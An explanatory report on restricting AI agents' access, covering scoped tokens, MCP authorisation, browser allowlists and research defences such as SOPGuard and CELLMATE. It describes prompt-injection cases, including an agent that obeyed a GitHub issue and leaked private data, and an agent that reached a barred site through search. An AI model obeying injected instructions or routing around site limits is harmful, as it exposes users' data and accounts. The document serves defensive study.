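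GitLab, a rival code-hosting service, used to offer less control than GitHub. Its development plan, *Fine-grained Personal Access Tokens*, criticises the older `api` and `read_api` scopes because users couldn't limit them to particular projects. GitLab's *Limit credential exposure with fine-grained personal access tokens*, updated in August 2026, gives the example of a maintainer on 20 projects. One of the maintainer's tokens could read the source code of all 20, change the automated jobs that build and release the software, and decrypt the secrets those jobs use.

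The same post announced that fine-grained tokens were ready for general use in GitLab 19.2. They divide operations more finely than GitHub's do:

| Token | Where it works | How it divides operations |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, classic | Every repository the user can reach | Broad scopes, such as `repo` |
| GitHub, fine-grained | Selected repositories of one owner, plus reading public ones | Usually read or write for each type of resource |
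| GitLab, older | Every project the user can reach | Broad scopes, such as `api` |
| GitLab, fine-grained | Selected groups or projects | Create, read, update and delete, set separately for each type of resource |

For Task A, this could let an agent add comments without letting it edit or close issues, if GitLab treats a new comment as a creation rather than an update to the issue. The user should test this in a spare project, including with a comment that contains the line `/close`. GitLab treats some lines in comments as commands, so the agent might still be able to close an issue by commenting, despite the narrower token.

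GitLab's expiry rules are no stricter than GitHub's. According to GitLab's *Fine-grained personal access tokens*, a token expires at midnight UTC on the date the user chooses, or after 365 days if they don't choose one. The older type of token still works by default. On GitLab.com, the owner of a top-level group can set a date after which older tokens can't access its projects. On a company's own GitLab server, the equivalent setting stops people from creating tokens of the older type, but existing ones work until they expire.

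### A purchase limit for Task B

A shop with an API might offer a scope for placing orders. An agent's program would request it like this:

```text
scope=orders:create
```

The user sees a request for permission to place orders and can only accept or refuse it. The scope doesn't specify a product, price or number of orders. The shop could define a scope such as `orders:create:max50`, but it would need a separate scope for every other amount, and more for each combination of product and address.

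*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), or RFC 9396, lets a program send a structured description instead. It goes in a parameter called `authorization_details`, as a list of JSON objects. The grant for Task B could look like this:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "shop_purchase",
    "actions": ["create_order"],
    "identifier": "coffee-maker-1234",
    "quantity": 1,
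    "max_total": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "50.00" },
    "total_includes": ["tax", "delivery"],
    "deliver_to": "usual-address",
    "payment_method": "saved-card-1",
    "max_orders": 1,
    "expires": "2026-12-01T23:59:59Z"
  }
]
```

The authorisation server checks that it recognises the type and that the fields make sense, and refuses the request if they don't. It can then ask the user to approve one coffee maker for at most $50, delivered to the usual address. If the user approves, the server issues an access token for that purchase and tells the program which details the token covers. When an order arrives, the shop compares it with those details before taking payment.

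RFC 9396 requires only the `type` field. It defines a few optional fields that many services might want, including `actions` and `identifier`, and leaves the rest to whoever designs the type. The type `shop_purchase` and its price limit are made up for this example, and no shop has to support them. The shop also has to enforce the limits on price and number of orders. If it only records them, the JSON restricts the agent no more than the plain scope does.

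### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server presents a service's operations as tools, and a client in the agent program calls the tools the model selects. MCP launched in November 2024 without authorisation rules, as Dhamsania recounts, and gained an OAuth-based framework in March 2025. The current version dates from 28 July 2026, and Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, plan the next for 30 March 2027.

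Authorisation is still optional in the Model Context Protocol. The current specification's *Authorization* section (2026) says that a server that supports it over the web should follow the OAuth rules, while a server that runs on the user's machine and communicates directly with the client should take its credentials from the environment. Under the OAuth rules, a client must state which server it wants a token for, and the server must refuse tokens issued for other servers. A malicious server therefore can't use a token it receives to access another server that follows these rules.

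The rules on scopes are weaker. A server should tell the client which scopes an operation needs, and the client should request only those. If the server doesn't specify any, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. Under the specification, that list should contain only the minimum scopes for basic use, but the protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. If a server makes this mistake, a client that follows the rules can request every possible scope.

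Scopes can also accumulate. Suppose a client has a token for `files:read` and the model tries to change a file. The server rejects the request and names `files:write` as the missing scope. The client should then request a new token with both scopes, and keep the existing scopes in any later request. This lets an agent start with very little access, which is better than granting everything on the first day. But the model may have tried to change the file because of an injected instruction, so whoever approves the new scope should first find out why the agent needs it.

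The core specification doesn't build on any of the three standards for token exchange, proof of possession or structured requests, but services can add them. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists "agent identity" as a priority area.

An MCP server that connects to another service, such as GitHub, usually needs two credentials. The client sends one to the MCP server, and the server uses the other to access GitHub. The server must not pass the client's token on to GitHub. A user who limits the client's token may therefore still leave the server with a GitHub token that gives access to every private repository.

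### When the key allows too much

*GitHub MCP Exploited*, published by the security company Invariant Labs in May 2025, describes an attack that depended on that second credential. The company's researchers connected an agent to GitHub's official MCP server with a token that covered both the public and the private repositories of a test account. They then opened an issue in a public repository, as any stranger could, asking for more information about the project's author.

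When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, the agent read this one and followed its instructions. It opened the private repositories and copied personal information from them into a pull request (a proposed code change) that anyone could read. GitHub accepted every request because the token allowed the agent to read the private repositories and write to the public one, not because of a programming error in GitHub's server.

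The token for Task A would have stopped this attack when the agent tried to open a private repository. Two narrow tokens would not have stopped it if the same agent held both and one could read the private repositories while the other could write to the public one. Microsoft makes the same point about agents with access to email, files and code, where each connection can look harmless by itself. Anyone reviewing an agent's permissions therefore has to consider all its keys together.

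Some people give an agent a broad key because the service doesn't offer a narrow one. For example, a volunteer may want an agent to comment on a public GitHub project they don't belong to. Fine-grained tokens don't allow this, so the volunteer needs a classic token, which also gives the agent access to their own repositories. They could route the agent's requests through a proxy that holds the token and allows only comments on that project, or they could post the agent's draft themselves, which is much less work for a single comment.

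Some users could get a narrow key but accept whatever scopes the program requests, because a long list is hard to judge and a refusal may stop the program from working. Suggested settings help. GitLab, for example, now proposes permissions when a user describes the task in words. The user still has to check the proposal, since a vague description can produce broader permissions than the task needs.

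### Stolen keys, and harm within the scope

People often publish keys by accident, usually by saving them in a file with their code. Hutchings and colleagues cite the security firm GitGuardian, which counted more than 28 million secrets published in public GitHub repositories in one year. The count includes all kinds of passwords and keys, and most of them may have had nothing to do with agents.

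Cloudflare has made its own keys easier to detect when they leak. New keys begin with a recognisable prefix and end with a checksum, a few characters calculated from the rest, so a scanner can distinguish a real key from random text. GitHub scans each new version of the code in a repository. If it finds a Cloudflare key in a public repository, it notifies Cloudflare, which automatically revokes the key and emails the owner. If the repository is private, GitHub only warns the owner. Scanning doesn't help when a key is stolen from a laptop, and a thief may use a published key before the scanner finds it. A narrow scope and a short expiry reduce the damage in both cases.

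Even the narrowest scope doesn't restrict what the agent writes in a comment. An injected instruction could make the agent use the Task A token to recommend a malicious download under the owner's name, and GitHub would accept the comment.

### How common is over-granting?

Over-granting means giving a key more permissions than its agent needs. Most of the available figures measure related problems instead. Mittelstand Cafe's *MCP-Spezifikation 2026-07-28*, a German trade article, reports a May 2026 study in which Fudan University researchers found 7,973 MCP servers on the internet and could see the tools of 3,233 of them (40.55 percent) without authentication. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Nearly all of the 119 had errors in how they registered new clients.

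Those results cover whether a server checks who is calling, not what a caller can do. A server with perfect authentication might still accept tokens that can delete everything. The researchers could test only those 119 servers, and the rest may be better or worse.

Dhamsania also cites researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, who found that attacks succeeded 78.3 percent of the time against an agent connected to five MCP servers. This is a reason to worry about connecting an agent to several servers, but Dhamsania doesn't describe the attacks or the model, and narrower permissions might have made many of the successful attacks harmless.

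An organisation can measure over-granting in its own accounts by listing the permissions on each agent's key, comparing them with several weeks of the service's logs, and counting those the agent never used. AWS recommends a review like this every quarter. An unused permission isn't always a mistake, because some tasks are rare, but somebody should be able to explain why the agent still has it.

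## Limiting a browser agent by account and by site

A user can't limit a session cookie to one operation, but can choose which cookies the agent's browser holds, whose account they belong to and which sites the agent may open. The simplest measure is to let the agent work logged out. If the task requires a login, the user can give the agent a separate browser profile, then a second account with fewer permissions, then a list of allowed sites, and these three measures work best together.

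### Work logged out

Without session cookies, an agent can do only what any visitor to a site can do. For Task A on a public repository, it can read the issues and draft a comment, which the user pastes into their own browser. An injected instruction could spoil the draft, but it couldn't change the repository. For Task B, the agent can compare coffee makers and send the user a link to one that costs less than $50 with tax and delivery, and the user then logs in and pays.

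The drawback is that a person has to finish every task. That hardly matters for one comment, but it defeats the purpose of an agent that answers twenty issues a day. The approach also fails if the repository is private, because the agent can't see the issues.

Many shops let people buy without an account, so a logged-out agent can still spend money if its user types a card number into the chat. Doing so exposes the number to prompt injection, just as pasting an API key into the chat exposes the key.

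A logged-out browser on the user's computer is still on the user's network. In W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), the minutes of a discussion at the web's main standards body, one participant compared an agent hijacked by prompt injection to a request forgery that changes a router's settings. The attacker needs no data from the user and no reply. A company's internal pages may be exposed in the same way if they accept requests from any computer on the office network.

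### Use a separate browser profile

A browser profile has its own cookies, saved passwords, history and extensions. The user can create one for the agent and log in only to the site the task requires. In the attack on Operator, the agent could not have reached the private email address on Hacker News if its profile had been logged in only to GitHub.

For Task A, a separate profile keeps the agent out of the user's mail, bank and shop accounts, but the agent can still do everything the user is allowed to do on GitHub, including deleting the repository. For Task B, the profile limits the agent to the shop, where it can still use the saved cards and addresses. The user only has to log in once more and remember which window the agent uses.

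An agent with a separate browser profile can still reach the user's other accounts. Browser sync can copy saved passwords into the new profile. If the user logs in to GitHub through a Google account, the agent may also be able to open that account's mail, including password-reset messages for other sites. Logging in with a separate GitHub password avoids this. An agent that can run commands on the computer may be able to read the other profile's files, so it needs its own operating-system account or a virtual machine.

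A participant in the W3C discussion proposed a similar arrangement for each task. At the start, the user would confirm that the agent may, for example, read and act in Gmail, and the agent would be logged out of everything else.

### Give the agent a second account

A second account with fewer permissions limits what the agent can do on the site. The service enforces the limit, so it holds regardless of what the agent clicks or what text has misled it.

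GitHub normally lets anyone with an account comment on issues in a public repository, so for Task A the agent's account needs no role in the project. In an organisation's private repository, an administrator can give the agent's account the Read role, which lets it comment but not change the code. This doesn't work in a private repository that belongs to a personal account, because every collaborator there can change the code.

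Inside a public repository, a browser agent with an outsider's account has fewer rights than an agent with the scoped token for Task A. The token acts for the owner, so it can delete other people's comments and close their issues, while the outsider's account can edit or delete only its own comments. Outside that repository, the browser agent has more rights, because its account can comment on most public projects on GitHub and the token can write only to the selected repository.

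Giving the agent its own account takes work, and the account may need a paid seat in the organisation. The agent's comments also appear under its own name, which may disappoint a contributor who hoped to hear from the maintainer.

Most shops have only one role, customer. For Task B, the user can instead limit what the account contains by giving the agent a separate account with no saved card and a $50 gift balance. The agent then can't spend more than $50 in total, which rules out the ten orders at $49. It could still buy the wrong thing or send it to the wrong address. The user also loses the main account's membership benefits on these orders, and may find it hard to turn an unused gift balance back into cash.

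### Allow only named sites

An allowlist names the sites an agent may open and blocks the rest. Organisations that manage Chrome can set one for a profile or a group of computers by blocking all addresses and then listing exceptions. The list for Task A contains GitHub and any other domains needed to display its pages. The agent can't open an attacker's server, even if a GitHub issue links to it.

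A list of sites can't separate one GitHub repository from another, because they all have the same origin. An agent signed in to the owner's account could still copy text from a private repository into a public issue. Rules for particular paths are less reliable than rules for whole sites, since a page can replace its contents without the browser navigating to a new address.

For Task B, the list contains the shop. If the shop takes payments on another company's site, the user can leave that site off the list, so the agent can fill the basket but not pay. This does not prevent a purchase if the shop itself has a saved card and a one-click order button.

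How much a list of allowed sites reduces an agent's usefulness depends on how predictable the task is. An issue often links to documentation or an error log on another site, which the agent can't open unless somebody adds that site to the list. An agent also can't compare prices across the web if its list includes only one shop.

Participants in the W3C discussion disagreed about how much such lists achieve. One favoured a fixed "outer envelope" that would limit the sites where an agent may act for a given request and control pasting and the filling in of passwords or card numbers. He expected this to remove much of the opportunity for attack, leaving a smaller "inner envelope" of permitted actions where defences in the model might often be enough. Another objected that a shop could use injected text to steer the agent towards a slightly overpriced product without breaking any rule about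 sites or price limits. A trick that works on a widely used agent would affect all its users, whereas human shoppers differ in what persuades them.

The reply was that an expensive sweater is less frightening than a stranger's comment that can make the agent read the user's email. That order of priorities seems right. In Task B, a hijacked agent confined to one shop might pay $49 for a $35 coffee maker, but an unconfined one might also leak the user's email.

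### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Writing a new list for every task is tedious, so Google designed a way for Chrome to draw one up. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes this design, called Agent Origin Sets. For Task B, it would work as follows:

1. The user asks for a coffee maker. The planner, a Gemini model that reads pages and chooses actions, proposes the sites it wants to use.
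2. A gating function decides which of those origins are relevant to the task. It never receives untrusted page content, so a product review can't address it directly.
3. Chrome puts each approved origin in one of two sets. The planner may read a read-only origin, such as a review site. On a read-writable origin, such as the shop, it may also click and type.
4. Chrome withholds the content of all other origins from the planner. This includes frames inside a permitted page, so the planner wouldn't receive an unrelated advertisement.
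5. If the planner wants to visit a new origin, a separate model checks whether the origin is relevant before Chrome adds it and opens the page. The same check applies when a page tries to navigate by itself.
6. Before Chrome carries out any action, another model, the User Alignment Critic, decides whether the action serves the user's request.

The navigation check has an extra rule for addresses that the planner writes itself. Chrome allows only known, public ones, because an address can contain stolen data. Ordinary code applies this rule the same way each time, so no model has to recognise the theft.

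The User Alignment Critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, not the raw page. If it vetoes the action, it gives the planner feedback so the planner can try something else. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user. Parker accepts that the critic has less context than the planner, but its job is simpler, since it only has to approve or reject each action.

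The isolation keeps an attacker's text from reaching the critic directly. The text could still influence the critic indirectly, because the planner has read the page and chooses what to propose. In Task A, the critic can't detect a bad comment unless the metadata includes the comment's text, but including it may let the attacker get words to the critic through the planner. In Task B, an order for an overpriced coffee maker would look to the critic like exactly what the user requested.

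The two sets limit where data can go, but data can still move from any readable origin to any writable one. If the user's mail and the shop were both in the sets, a hijacked planner could copy a message into the shop's order notes. Like an allowlist, the sets also can't separate a private repository from a public issue on GitHub, because both are on the same site.

Google released a simpler version first. According to Parker, it tracked only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to learn how the restrictions affected real tasks before tuning them. That version could limit where the agent clicked and typed, but it had no separate limit on what the agent read. In University of Washington tests in early 2026, Gemini in Chrome read a frame from another site, which fits this account. The tests don't prove that the readable set was missing, because a gating function might have classified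 the frame as relevant to a question about Alice's animals.

Google now calls the feature auto browse. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how its engineers test the protections on thousands of simulated websites. The agent reaches these sites at real web addresses, which makes it less likely to detect the test. A user can repeat the Washington test to check whether the current version withholds frames.

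Withholding content from an agent also has drawbacks. In the W3C discussion, one participant argued that an agent should never see a different page from the one its user sees, because attacks on the agent would become impossible to diagnose. Another expected users to be frustrated when the agent couldn't help with something they could see on the screen. Even advertisements are hard to filter, because someone planning a trip might want the agent to notice an offer of a cheap flight but not a false virus warning.

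### Site permissions in Claude's and ChatGPT's extensions

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer agents as Chrome extensions. When Anthropic began its pilot of Claude for Chrome in August 2025, users could grant or revoke the agent's access to individual sites in the extension's settings. Anthropic also blocked some categories of site, including financial services. For Task A, a user could approve GitHub alone. But the extension that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested had Chrome's permission to access every domain, so the narrower site limits depended on Anthropic's code.

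OpenAI closed Atlas in August 2026 and moved its browsing features to a Chrome extension. ChatGPT's desktop app also has a built-in browser, which since 25 August has been able to use tools that websites offer to agents, according to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*. Atlas was a separate application, so a user could limit what the agent could reach by keeping few logins in it. The extension works in the profile where the user installs it, with all the logins already there, so using a separate profile is now more important.

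Vendors change these settings often. Before relying on the site permissions of either extension, a user or administrator should find out:

- whether permission to read a site is separate from permission to click and type there;
- whether approving a site also exposes frames from other sites on its pages;
- how long an approval lasts, and where to revoke it; and
- whether an administrator can set a list that users can't extend.

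The user should also ask the agent to open a harmless site that isn't on the list, by its address, then through a search result, and then through a link on a permitted page. The agent that searched for Hacker News after a rule barred it from going there directly would have passed only the first test.

Chrome has its own setting for which sites an extension may read and change. A limit set there is better than one set inside the extension, because the vendor's code could fail to enforce its own limit. Chrome's setting may not cover an extension that controls pages through the browser's debugging interface, though, so the same test applies.

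### Tracking where the agent's data came from

An agent sometimes needs two sites for one task, and a list of allowed sites that includes both doesn't stop the agent from carrying private data from one to the other. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens and presents a defence that tracks the data itself.

The researchers tested two kinds of flow, the first without an attacker. A page contained a frame from another site, and the user asked the agent to summarise the page and write the summary in a text box. The agent included the frame's private data every time. This result is specific to frames, as the researchers observed no such leaks when the agent visited two separate pages with no injected text.

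In the second kind of flow, the user first had the agent do a task involving private data on one page, such as a bank or an insurance portal. The user then gave it an ordinary task on a second page, where an attacker had left instructions to write out the private data that was still in the agent's history. The researchers used ten categories of private page and five of public page, mostly synthetic copies of the kinds of site people use. They counted a leak only if the text matched the targeted data exactly.

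The researchers wrote one set of injected instructions by hand. They produced another by having a language model rewrite the instructions repeatedly and keeping the versions that worked best. The table shows the results for bank data in BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, running on GPT-5.4.

| Page where the attacker left instructions | Leaks with handwritten instructions | Leaks with optimised instructions |
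|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 73% |
| Discord | 41% | 50% |
| GitHub | 78% | 88% |
| Reddit | 27% | 65% |
| Google Forms | 100% | 100% |

Results may have been worst on Google Forms because the attacker owned the whole form, and filling in fields is what a user would ask the agent to do there. The commercial browsers also leaked private data. Across the ten categories of data, Atlas leaked in 12 of 30 attempts on GitHub pages and 29 of 30 on Google Forms. Wang and colleagues ran each combination only three times on these browsers because they had to run the tests by hand, so the individual rates are rough.

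SOPGuard is a defence that attaches an origin label to everything the agent reads. Suppose the agent reads an insurance claim and is later about to type a summary of it into a GitHub comment. SOPGuard prompts the model to identify the earlier items the summary came from, then gives the summary their labels. Just before the agent types, ordinary code compares those labels with the origin of the page. The insurance label doesn't match GitHub, so the browser pauses and prompts the user to approve or deny the transfer.

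A simpler design would label the summary with every site in the agent's history, much as Trail of Bits proposed restricting an agent based on all the origins that have entered its chat. This is safer, but it would flag a GitHub comment because the agent had visited a shop earlier. SOPGuard's more selective labels depend on the model to identify where its own text came from. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3, the predicted labels overlapped with human annotators' labels by at least 95.5 percent on average, for histories of two to ten origins. GPT-5.4-mini did somewhat worse.

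Adding SOPGuard cut the leak rate in the main tests to zero. The browser took 2.07 to 5.79 percent longer to finish its tasks, and its success rate on four sets of tasks didn't change significantly. The extra calls to the model also cost money.

Wang and colleagues' count of zero violations excludes transfers the user approved, so a user who clicks "Approve" without reading could still leak the data. They also tried instructions written to make the model mislabel its text. The handwritten versions made almost no difference, while optimised versions succeeded slightly more often after many more attempts. They expect that stronger attacks are possible.

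SOPGuard also has the usual limitation that it does not catch leaks within one origin. If the agent copied a private GitHub repository into a public GitHub issue, both would have the same origin label and no warning would appear. The check runs when the agent types into a page, so it is poorly suited to catching data hidden in a web address, which Chrome's rule on model-written addresses is meant to catch.

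An alternative is to detect the injected text before the agent obeys it. Wang and colleagues tried five detectors, and none had both few misses and few false alarms across the five kinds of page. One of them, WebSentinel, missed almost no attacks and wrongly flagged 6 percent of clean GitHub pages, which might be tolerable, but also 44 percent of clean Google Forms.

### The proposal for restricted WebDriver BiDi sessions

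Agents from different developers often control a browser through an automation protocol. W3C's *WebDriver BiDi* (2026) is a draft standard for one such protocol, originally used for software testing. Europa Press' *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026) reports that the protocol assumes complete trust between the browser and the program controlling it. That assumption is reasonable in testing, because the tester owns everything involved, but it is dangerous when an agent controls someone's logged-in browser.

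In November 2026, Google engineers working on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, proposed a "restricted session" for agents. The agent would start with only the browser's default permissions and would have to request any others. The browser would keep an access control list of the sites the agent may visit, the commands it may send and the events it may receive. These permissions could apply to the whole session or only to certain tabs.

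WebDriver BiDi already has separate commands for many of the things an agent does, so a list can remove some of the most dangerous ones. The proposal is still taking shape, but a list for Task A might look like this:

| Command | What it does | Setting for Task A |
|---|---|---|
| `browsingContext.navigate` | Opens an address | Allow, for GitHub only |
| `browsingContext.captureScreenshot` | Takes a picture of the page | Allow |
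| `input.performActions` | Clicks, types and scrolls | Allow |
| `script.evaluate` | Runs the agent's own code in the page | Refuse |
| `storage.getCookies` | Reads cookies, including session cookies | Refuse |

Refusing the command that exposes the session cookie would keep a hijacked agent from copying the cookie and using it outside the browser, where none of these limits apply. Refusing to run code would also block ways of acting on a page without clicking anything.

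Infobae describes a user who lets an agent visit a page but not click its buttons or fill in its fields, so that it can gather information without logging in or buying anything. For Task B, the user could let the agent browse a shop and block an outside payment site. TecnoAndroid's *Chrome studia permessi per agenti AI* stresses that the browser would enforce the block even if the agent acted as though it had permission. This is the main advantage over a rule in the agent's instructions, which the model can be made to ignore by instructions injected into a page.

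Chrome could also mark the tabs that an agent is operating and let the user revoke access partway through, pause the session or stop the agent. Revoking access can prevent the agent from posting more comments, but it can't undo those already posted.

The engineers acknowledge that the permissions are coarse. Once an agent is allowed to click on a page, the browser can't distinguish an ordinary button from one that deletes information. A second account would therefore remain useful even if browsers adopted the proposal, because the service would still block any deletion the account isn't permitted to make.

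Nobody can rely on restricted sessions yet. Harrelson's *PSA* (2023) explains that new WebDriver BiDi features in Chromium must go through an "Intent to Prototype" and later an "Intent to Ship". The proposal for restricted sessions has reached only the first stage, and Google has announced no release date. The engineers hope to make it work across browsers, but they haven't settled how users would grant permissions or how fine-grained the controls would be. Qué!'s *Google le pone correa a los agentes IA de Chrome* (2026) predicts that agents will need authorisation before they navigate, click or run scripts, which could mean many requests in a single task.

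### Other extensions in the agent's browser

Limiting the agent doesn't limit the other software in its browser. According to Chrome's guidance for developers, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*, an extension with access to a site can run its own JavaScript there and manipulate the page. A malicious or compromised extension could insert an instruction into a GitHub issue after the page has loaded. The agent would then read the instruction on a site on its allowlist, although no one had posted it on GitHub.

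The extension might be able to act without the agent. It can click buttons and read pages with the user's session, and neither a restriction on WebDriver BiDi commands nor an allowlist that covers only the agent's actions would apply to it.

The agent's profile should therefore contain no extensions, except the agent itself if it runs as an extension. An administrator can block users from installing others. A user setting up a profile at home should turn off extension sync so that the browser doesn't add extensions they installed earlier, such as a coupon finder.

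## Telling one action on a page from another

A list of allowed sites can keep a browser agent on GitHub, but it can't let the agent post a comment while stopping it from deleting the repository. A scoped API key can make that distinction. The requests a browser sends to a website identify operations in much the same way as API requests, so software that checks them can limit a browser agent's actions with some of a key's precision.

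CELLMATE, the system that Meng and colleagues built to confine browser agents, identifies an action by the request the browser sends to the website. Each request uses the HTTP protocol and has a method, an address and sometimes a body. GET requests normally fetch something, and POST requests normally change something. When a user adds an SSH key (a credential for uploading code) to a GitLab account, for example, the browser sends a POST request to an address ending in `/user_settings/ssh_keys`. That request stays the same however the agent reaches the page or the button, until GitLab changes its code.

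Most network controls don't distinguish between actions on a page. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sandboxes for AI agents whose network rules depend on a request's destination, its protocol and the identity of the server. Rules like these can block an unknown server, but they treat posting a comment on GitHub the same as deleting a repository.

### The agent sitemap

To apply a rule about orders, CELLMATE has to identify which request places an order. It uses an agent sitemap, a file that lists and names a website's security-relevant requests. Each entry contains the method, the address pattern, a short description in English and, where necessary, the part of the body that identifies the request. Some entries also specify a value that a rule will need, such as the order total, and where to find it.

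Meng and colleagues expect a site's developers to write this file and publish it at a fixed address on the site. They compare the work to writing API documentation. A company's administrator or a trusted outside group could also write one, like the group that maintains EasyList, a list that ad blockers use to remove ads.

The same people can then write policies that use the names in the sitemap. A policy allows an action, denies it, or allows it on a condition. Policies must also be comparable, so that when two cover the same action, CELLMATE can tell which permits less.

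### Buying the coffee maker

Suppose the user in Task B types "buy a coffee maker on Amazon for at most $50". CELLMATE prepares the grant before the agent opens any page:

1. A language model receives the task and lists the sites that it names. If the user had written only "buy a coffee maker", CELLMATE would grant no access, because the task doesn't identify a shop.
2. The model receives the task again, with Amazon's policies and their descriptions. It selects the smallest set that the task requires and fills in the limit of 50.
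3. CELLMATE shows the user the selected policies and the limit. The user can change them before confirming.
4. A Chrome extension applies the confirmed policies to every request from the agent's browser session. They stay fixed until the user changes them.

The model that selects the policies never receives a web page, so an instruction hidden in a product review can't affect its choice. The agent reads the reviews later but can't change the policies.

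For this task, the main requests and rules might be:

| What the agent does | Request | Name in the sitemap | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the cart | `GET /gp/cart/view.html*` | `ViewCart` | Allow |
| Adds the coffee maker | `POST /cart*` | `UpdateCart` | Allow |
| Places the order | `POST /checkout/p/*/spc/place-order*` | `PlaceOrder` | Allow if the total is at most $50 |

The extension also blocks requests to sites that the task doesn't involve, except servers that Amazon's pages need for things like product pictures. In the attack on Operator, this block would have kept the agent out of Hacker News however it tried to get there, because the user's task named only GitHub.

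Checking the total is harder than checking the address. Amazon's order request doesn't contain the total, which appears only on the checkout page, and the browser discards that page before it sends the order. The extension therefore monitors the total on the page and stores the latest value. If the agent changes the quantity from one to two and orders immediately, the stored total could be out of date. Amazon prevents this by disabling the checkout button until it has updated the price. For sites that don't, the researchers put a small proxy between the agent and the browser to slow down rapid changes.

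The sitemap also has to identify the right number on the page. The researchers' example for Amazon takes the fourth line of the order summary, so an extra line for a discount could make the extension check the wrong amount. They recommend that developers give the total a label that would survive a redesign.

### Why a $50 limit needs a counter

The grant for Task B limits the number of orders as well as the price, because otherwise two carts at $49 each would pass. CELLMATE can count the requests that match an action and use the count in the condition:

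```text
allow PlaceOrder if total <= 50 and orders_so_far < 1
```

Meng and colleagues call this a stateful policy, because the decision depends on what has already happened. The extension keeps the count in the browser's storage, and the user or an administrator sets the maximum.

The extension counts order requests, which aren't always completed purchases. If the shop rejects the card, the agent has still used its only order, and the user has to permit another. That is annoying, but it is better than buying the same item twice. The count also leaves out orders that the same account places outside this browser. The shop could keep a more reliable count if it accepted tokens with a spending limit.

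Even with a counter, a hijacked agent could spend the $50 on something the shop sells other than a coffee maker, unless the policy's author added the product as another value to check.

A request-level rule can be narrower than the service's own keys. GitHub's token for Task A can't allow new comments without also allowing edits and deletions, but a sitemap could list the request that creates a comment separately from those that edit or delete one. A policy could then allow that request once and refuse the others.

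### How well language models choose the policies

The researchers tested the selection step with three models on 209 tasks adapted from WebBench, a collection of tasks for web agents. Two researchers separately labelled each task with the smallest set of policies it needed, then settled their disagreements. A model's answer counted as correct only if it matched that set.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
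|---|---|---|---|
| Policies for 149 retail tasks | 96.6% | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| Policies for 36 travel tasks | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Policies for 24 version-control tasks | 95.8% | 100% | 95.8% |
| Policies and limits for 32 retail tasks | 84.4% | 81.3% | 96.9% |

The last row matters most for Task B, which needs both the right policy and the right number. Gemini got six of the 32 tasks wrong and Claude got one wrong. Models often omitted a value that the task only implied. For example, when a task said to put a hair dryer in the cart and then change the quantity to three, they often left out the quantity for the first step.

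Some of the other mistakes were in the choice of policies. One task was to put a sofa costing less than $300 on a wishlist. The model chose a policy for adding items to a shopping cart under a price limit, apparently because the task mentioned a price. In other cases a model selected more policies than necessary, or left one out. A missing policy only stops the task, but a user will catch an unnecessary one only by reading the confirmation carefully.

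The models also had to identify the right sites. On a separate set of tasks that named zero to three sites, they were correct 93.1 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the number of sites. When a task mentioned a Sony television's product page but no shop, models often chose Sony's own site.

These scores may be higher than ordinary users would get. The researchers rewrote the WebBench tasks to name the site naturally and include realistic limits, and they wrote the policies themselves. A real shop's policies might have less helpful descriptions, and a real user might ask for "something cheap".

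### The twelve attacks on GitLab

To test enforcement, the researchers used WASP, a set of prompt injection attacks on web agents. The attacks had become weak. When the researchers repeated them, the attacks succeeded less than 17 percent of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7 percent against the other models tested. When an agent ignores an attack, the test doesn't show whether the software meant to confine the agent works.

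The researchers therefore assumed that the attacker already had complete control of the agent. They wrote 12 scripts, one for each of WASP's attacks on GitLab, that carried out the attacker's steps directly in the browser. The attacker's goals included stealing access tokens, deleting a project, adding their own SSH key to the account and becoming a collaborator.

The user's task was very similar to Task A, which was to open an issue and comment "we are working on it". (In a second task, the user wanted the agent to upvote the issue.) The model correctly selected policies for reading and writing issues, and the extension then blocked all 12 attacks.

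Every one of these attacks required an action outside the selected policies, so the result is good evidence that the extension can recognise and refuse a forbidden request even when the agent is fully hijacked. It doesn't measure how much harm an attacker could do, because none of the scripts tried to misuse the permission to write issues. A hijacked agent could have posted a comment linking to malicious software, and CELLMATE would have let it through. WASP's other attacks take place on Reddit and mostly involve phishing or harassment in comments that the agent is allowed to post. The researchers left those out because the action is legitimate even though the content is harmful.

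They also didn't measure how often the policies would stop an agent from finishing legitimate tasks across many websites, because they say existing benchmarks don't allow such a test.

The checks add little time. In 30 trials of 11 page navigations on GitLab, the total loading time rose from 13.93 seconds to 14.94 with 100 sitemap entries, an increase of 7.25 percent. With 300 entries it reached 16.02 seconds, an increase of 15 percent. An agent usually spends much longer waiting for its language model, so the user would hardly notice the delay.

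### What request-level rules miss

Someone has to write a sitemap for every site and update it whenever the site changes its requests. The researchers wrote GitLab's sitemap by hand, which covered 51 project operations. The work was easier because GitLab's code already lists the function that handles each request. They think software could produce sitemaps for sites built with the same tools. They had not yet taken the format to a standards body.

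Meng and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete or incorrect sitemap leaves the user with only the protection they have today. If the sitemap's author overlooks the request that deletes a repository, the omission may go unnoticed until an agent sends that request.

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes that sites publish a different file, `agent-permissions.json`, with rules for the site's resources, guidelines for actions, and links to any APIs that agents could use instead. A site could publish this file fairly easily, but neither format limits an agent unless the agent's software, the browser or another enforcement point applies the rules.

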